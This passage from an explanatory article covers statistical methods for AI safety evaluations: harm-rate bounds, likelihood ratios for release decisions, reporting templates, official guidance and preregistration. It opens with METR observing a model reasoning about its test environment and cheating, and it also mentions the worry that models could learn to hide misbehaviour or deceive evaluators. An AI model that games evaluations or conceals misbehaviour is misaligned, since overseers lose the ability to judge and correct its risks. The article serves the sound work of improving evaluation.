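Evidence can help determine how much weight to give this possibility. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about its evaluation environment, but doesn't report that the model underperformed. It was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Both a well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour well would have a clean record. METR thinks that telling them apart would require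 deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally have before a release.

### From test tasks to real ones

Random sampling lets an evaluator draw conclusions about the set of tasks the sample came from. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on similar questions, but Barnett and Thiergart note that real attackers don't take their tasks from a standard test.

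The gap between the rate of harmful answers in testing and the rate under attack can be very large. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one kind of request and never to any other. That kind makes up one in 10,000 of the requests the evaluator samples from, but 90% of the requests attackers send. A test of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time. The evaluator would then correctly report an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers for requests like those in the test, while the model would give harmful answers to 90% of attackers' requests.

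To draw any conclusion about attackers, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two groups of requests. For example, if no kind of request is more than ten times as common among attackers as in the test, the harm rate among attackers is at most ten times the test rate, so the bound would be 5.7%. The test data can't justify the factor of ten. For dangerous capabilities, the linking assumption is usually that the test is easier than the real task, which is why Righetti's questions about difficulty matter.

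Kaur tried to measure the distance between tests and real use by comparing two sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary questions to chatbots. On one measure of wording, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18, compared with 0.057 between the benchmarks and the ordinary questions. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than making the benchmarks larger.

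### A proposal to declare assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They list ten, which they say are not exhaustive. Three concern models that already exist, and the rest concern attempts to predict dangerous capabilities from "precursor" capabilities that should appear earlier:

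| Assumption to declare | Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether developers can justify it |
| --- | --- |
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for human misuse, much harder for AI acting on its own |
| A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse, unclear for AI acting on its own |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | Perhaps for misuse, unclear for AI acting on its own |
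| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered routes to harm that new models may open | Not yet for misuse, not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| The test tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Similar difficulties to those for existing models |
| Dangerous capabilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities | Similar difficulties to those for existing models |
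| The precursors appear early enough to give a warning | Not robustly |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the evaluations are accurate | Not without a track record, which doesn't exist yet |

They are more pessimistic about AI acting on its own because it is no longer enough for evaluators to outdo human attackers. Evaluators would have to find everything the model could do, including things no person would think of.

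Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators stop development if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger, or if a developer can't show that its assumptions hold. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They say nobody can currently meet that standard for several items in the table. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore halt the development of any high-risk system whose safety case relied on those items. People who think the risk is catastrophic may accept this. Others could reject the rule and still support the requirement to publish and review the assumptions.

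A published list should also cover assumptions missing from these ten, including how the evaluator grouped the trials, what counted as one trial and how the scorer treated cheating.

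## Reporting a result and acting on it

After an evaluator publishes a result and its assumptions, readers still have to interpret it. Royall separated three questions that people often try to answer with a single p-value: what the data are evidence for, what to believe, and what to do.

Suppose a model fails all 59 of its attempts to break into practice networks, and everyone agrees that its true success rate is either 5%, which would be dangerous, or 1%, which would be acceptable. The evidence favours 1% over 5% by (0.99/0.95)^59, or about 11 to 1. To judge how probable each rate is now, they also need the odds they gave the two rates before the test. To decide whether to release the model, they must also compare the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of delaying an acceptable one.

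| Odds of danger before the test | Probability of danger after it | Release if a wrong release costs 5 times as much as a needless delay? | Release if it costs 100 times as much? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 1 | 47% | No | No |
| Even | 8% | Yes | No |
| 1 to 20 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |

The p-value against a 5% rate is 0.048 in every row.

In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), Mayo writes that Royall's division sounds sensible only "at first". Under her severity requirement, the strength of evidence depends on how often the test would go wrong, whereas Royall thought error rates belonged to the question of what to do. But severity doesn't include the harm from a wrong release either, so someone has to estimate that harm whichever account is right.

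### How costs set the standard of proof

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur derives the strength of evidence that a developer needs before releasing a model. Releasing it has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is dangerous times the cost of a wrong release. Delaying it has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is acceptable times the cost of a needless delay. The developer should release the model only if the first cost is no greater than the second. If L is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay, this means

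odds of danger after the test ≤ 1/L

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are the odds before it, O0, times the likelihood ratio of danger to acceptable risk. The developer can therefore release the model if

P(result if dangerous) / P(result if acceptable) ≤ 1/(L × O0)

To justify release, the result must favour acceptable risk over danger by at least L × O0 to 1, where L is how many times worse a wrong release is than a delay, and O0 is the odds of danger before the result is known. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay and those odds are even, the result must favour acceptable risk by at least 100 to 1.

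The next table gives the number of clean trials this takes when the acceptable harm rate is half the dangerous rate. For comparison, the last column repeats the number needed at the conventional α of 0.05.

| Dangerous harm rate | Clean trials needed for 100 to 1 | Clean trials needed for p ≤ 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 29,956 |

In each row, the smaller number of trials favours the acceptable rate by only about 4.5 to 1. If the odds were even before the test, releasing the model makes sense only if a wrong release is at most 4.5 times as bad as a delay. If it is 100 times as bad, releasing makes sense only if the odds of danger were already 1 to 22 or lower. An evaluator who uses 0.05 out of habit and releases the model is still implicitly judging those odds and how bad each mistake would be.

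As with the 59-trial test, an acceptable model may easily produce at least one harmful output. A model with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% would average between four and five harmful outputs in 915 trials, and would produce none only about 1% of the time. Allowing some harmful outputs in a longer test helps here too. In 5,000 trials, up to 29 harmful outputs would still favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by more than 100 to 1, and a model with the acceptable rate would pass about 82% of the time.

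Someone also has to defend the values of L and O0. The cost ratio L is a judgement about whose losses matter and how much. A developer choosing L alone has a conflict of interest, because it would bear most of the losses from a delay while other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. In Kaur's example, a regulator chooses L. The odds O0 are an empirical estimate, which the evaluator should defend with evidence such as the results of earlier models. If the evaluator reports the likelihood ratio, anyone who disputes either number can substitute their own.

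Disagreements about these two numbers affect the size of the test less than one might expect. At a dangerous rate of 1% and L = 100, someone who puts the odds of danger at 1 to 10 needs 458 clean trials, and someone who puts them at 10 to 1 needs 1,372. A hundredfold difference in the odds only triples the number of trials, whereas lowering the dangerous rate by a factor of 100 multiplies it by about 100. Evaluators should probably spend more of their time debating which harm rate would be dangerous.

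Stephen Senn, in *Relevant significance?*, makes a similar complaint about clinical trials. He is not a great fan of conventional power calculations because they leave out cost, "whether measured in money or human suffering". When he worked in drug development, he considered what would happen after each kind of mistake. A company that wrongly drops a drug will never study it again, whereas one that wrongly pursues it will collect more data and can reverse its decision. For AI models, a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, because a developer can test a delayed model again but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

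### What a report should contain

A reader who wants to redo the inference needs six things:

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The hypothesis and threshold, and when the evaluator chose them | Picking a threshold that the result happens to meet |
| The unit and number of trials, and which trials share a prompt or task | Counting five answers to one prompt as five independent trials |
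| The number of successes and the scoring rule | Hiding a few successes behind "no significant difference" |
| A confidence interval or upper bound | Reading "no harmful outputs" as a harm rate of zero |
| Power against a named alternative | Taking comfort from a test that would probably have missed the danger |
| The elicitation method and the results of a positive control | Blaming the model for a failure of the evaluator's tools |

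For example, an evaluator might report that a model tried to break into 124 different practice networks, once each, and succeeded twice. The evaluator had set a threshold success rate of 5% before the test. The p-value for the hypothesis that the true rate is at least 5% is 0.0495, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is just under 5%. The test had 87% power against a true rate of 1%, and a model known to have the skill succeeded on 18 of 20 networks.

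A reader who thinks a 3% rate would be dangerous can calculate that the p-value against "at least 3%" is 0.28, so the test doesn't support the claim that the rate is below 3%. A reader choosing between rates of 1% and 5% can calculate that the result favours 1% by about 6 to 1, far short of 100 to 1. Neither reader could have done this if the evaluator had reported only that the model "showed no significant capability".

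The named alternative is useful for planning a test but is a poor cut-off for the result. Senn distinguishes the difference a researcher would be happy to find from the larger one they would not like to miss, and recommends using the second to choose the sample size. If the true difference is exactly this size, a trial with 80% power to detect it will be significant 80% of the time, but the estimate will reach that difference only about half the time. A developer who declares a model safe whenever the estimated uplift falls below the margin would therefore wrongly clear about half of the models whose true uplift equals the margin.

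Kaur proposes a much longer template, with 22 fields, that evaluators would fill in once for each category of harm. The fields include the cost ratio, the prior odds and the exact claim that the result supports. If evaluators suspect that a harm is too rare for any affordable benchmark to rule out, Kaur asks them to say so and name the other evidence for safety.

Kaur is too optimistic in claiming that a laboratory already holds all the data the template requires. One field is the probability that the procedure would draw out harmful behaviour from an acceptable model, which Kaur elsewhere calls even harder to estimate than the corresponding probability for a dangerous model. An evaluator who can't estimate it can still give an upper limit. If the procedure draws out harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one at most 30% of the time, a run that finds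 none favours the hypothesis of acceptable risk by at least 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1.

### How published reports measure up

Kaur also reviewed nine developer disclosures, published between 2023 and 2025, for models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4. Only one result in all nine included exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, presumably the four prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card. No disclosure gave enough information about how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

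Some reports from 2026 include more of the six items. OpenAI gave a threshold for GPT-Rosalind-6's biological-risk score, which it hadn't done for o1-preview on a similar test. How clearly a score exceeds its threshold depends on the number of questions. A model with a true rate of exactly 80%, the threshold, would score at least GPT-Rosalind-6's 85% about 13% of the time on 100 independent questions, but less than 0.01% of the time on 1,000. METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, so readers who disagree with its usual rule for scoring cheating can see how much the choice of rule affects the estimate.

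The way developers combine attempts can also mislead readers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the methods of eight developers, mentions results reported as "pass@5", which counts a question as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts would score about 23% on pass@5, so readers need to know which measure the threshold refers to.

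Academic benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, reports that 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It cautions that this doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. *Measuring what Matters* may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is a poor guide to developers' own safety tests.

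The problem predates current models. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey of language-processing papers, which found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and a 2020 study that found many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements papers claimed.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI, is voluntary, but CSET regards its safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models. Developers who sign the code accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can show that a risk is "conclusively ruled out". No number of failed attempts can rule out every nonzero success rate, so a developer who relies on this exception should first say which success rate it means to rule out.

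An appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is right for the conditions tested), external validity (it applies outside those conditions) and reproducibility (other people can obtain it again). According to the Future of Life Institute, the appendix also requires elicitation that minimises the chance that evaluators underestimate the model or that it deceives them, and that matches what potential attackers could do.

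In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and one of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In a companion publication that goes further into statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance, or misjudge uncertainty. It recommends a regression model that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that it measures uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

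The most specific advice comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The paper advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, use a power analysis to choose the number of questions where possible, run each question several times, report standard errors or intervals, keep full logs, and record the exact model version and settings.

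The Network also wants evaluators to develop their prompts and tools on different questions from those they use for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests a few questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning. Separating the questions prevents evaluators from choosing the prompts that happened to work best on the final ones, but it leaves fewer trials for the final claim. Showing that a success rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no successes, so an evaluator who tries each question once and keeps 20–30% of them for the final evaluation would need about 1,000 to 1,500 questions.

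The Network's document excludes uplift trials, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who follows all of its advice must still decide which success rate would be dangerous and how strong the evidence should be.

### Preregistration

Preregistering an evaluation means recording the plan for testing and analysis before collecting the data. The Network considers this best practice, and recommends that evaluators also review and approve the experiments and draft reports before getting access to the model. Kaur proposes that developers preregister the categories of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for release.

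*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that this is especially important for language models because most of the criteria for judging their answers are in ordinary language, which is easy to reword later. Before generating any data, the researchers therefore saved their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring scripts in a system that records every change. If they find a flaw afterwards, they keep the original file as the record for the experiments already run under it.

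Preregistration can't make up for a small sample. The physics study ran each of three models five times per set of tasks. If a model fails all five times, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 45%.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, the researchers analysed part of their data and then wrote down their predictions for the rest. They specified the direction and size of each effect, an equivalence margin of 0.05, and the wording they would use if a prediction failed. They then scored the remaining data once. Nine of the 13 outcomes matched the predictions exactly. Because the researchers had fixed the predictions in advance, readers can see that the other four did not match, and the researchers couldn't quietly widen the margin to include them.

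A reasonable objection is that models change too quickly for this. Vaccaro and colleagues say that leading models advance from week to week, while a large uplift trial can take months to plan, run and analyse. They propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and the results of earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would save time, but their list of published uplift studies has only nine entries, four of which lack an effect size. A regression on several benchmarks could fit the remaining five almost perfectly and still predict badly.

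For tests that don't involve people, an evaluator can preregister a procedure for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, enough that somebody could easily find a significant result by chance. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their final protocol and a rule for which future models would count. Six eligible models came out afterwards. The researchers used the first, Grok 4.20, for the main test and the other five to check whether the result lasted. Nobody could have tuned the analysis to these models, because none of them existed at registration.

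In safety testing, a fixed protocol may not bring out everything a new model can do, because its prompts and tools may have suited an older one. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can preregister a budget and a method for improving the elicitation on the tuning questions, and wait until just before the final test to fix the exact prompts. Publishing the plan for a biological test might also help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted repositories and arrange independent reviews before the evaluator collects data.

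Preregistration matters much more for claims that a model lacks a capability than for claims that it has one. If an evaluator finds a working attack with a prompt outside the protocol, the attack is still real, and the evaluator should report it. But if an evaluator tries several thresholds, scoring rules or sets of prompts and reports only the one that made the model look safe, the error guarantee behind the claim no longer holds.
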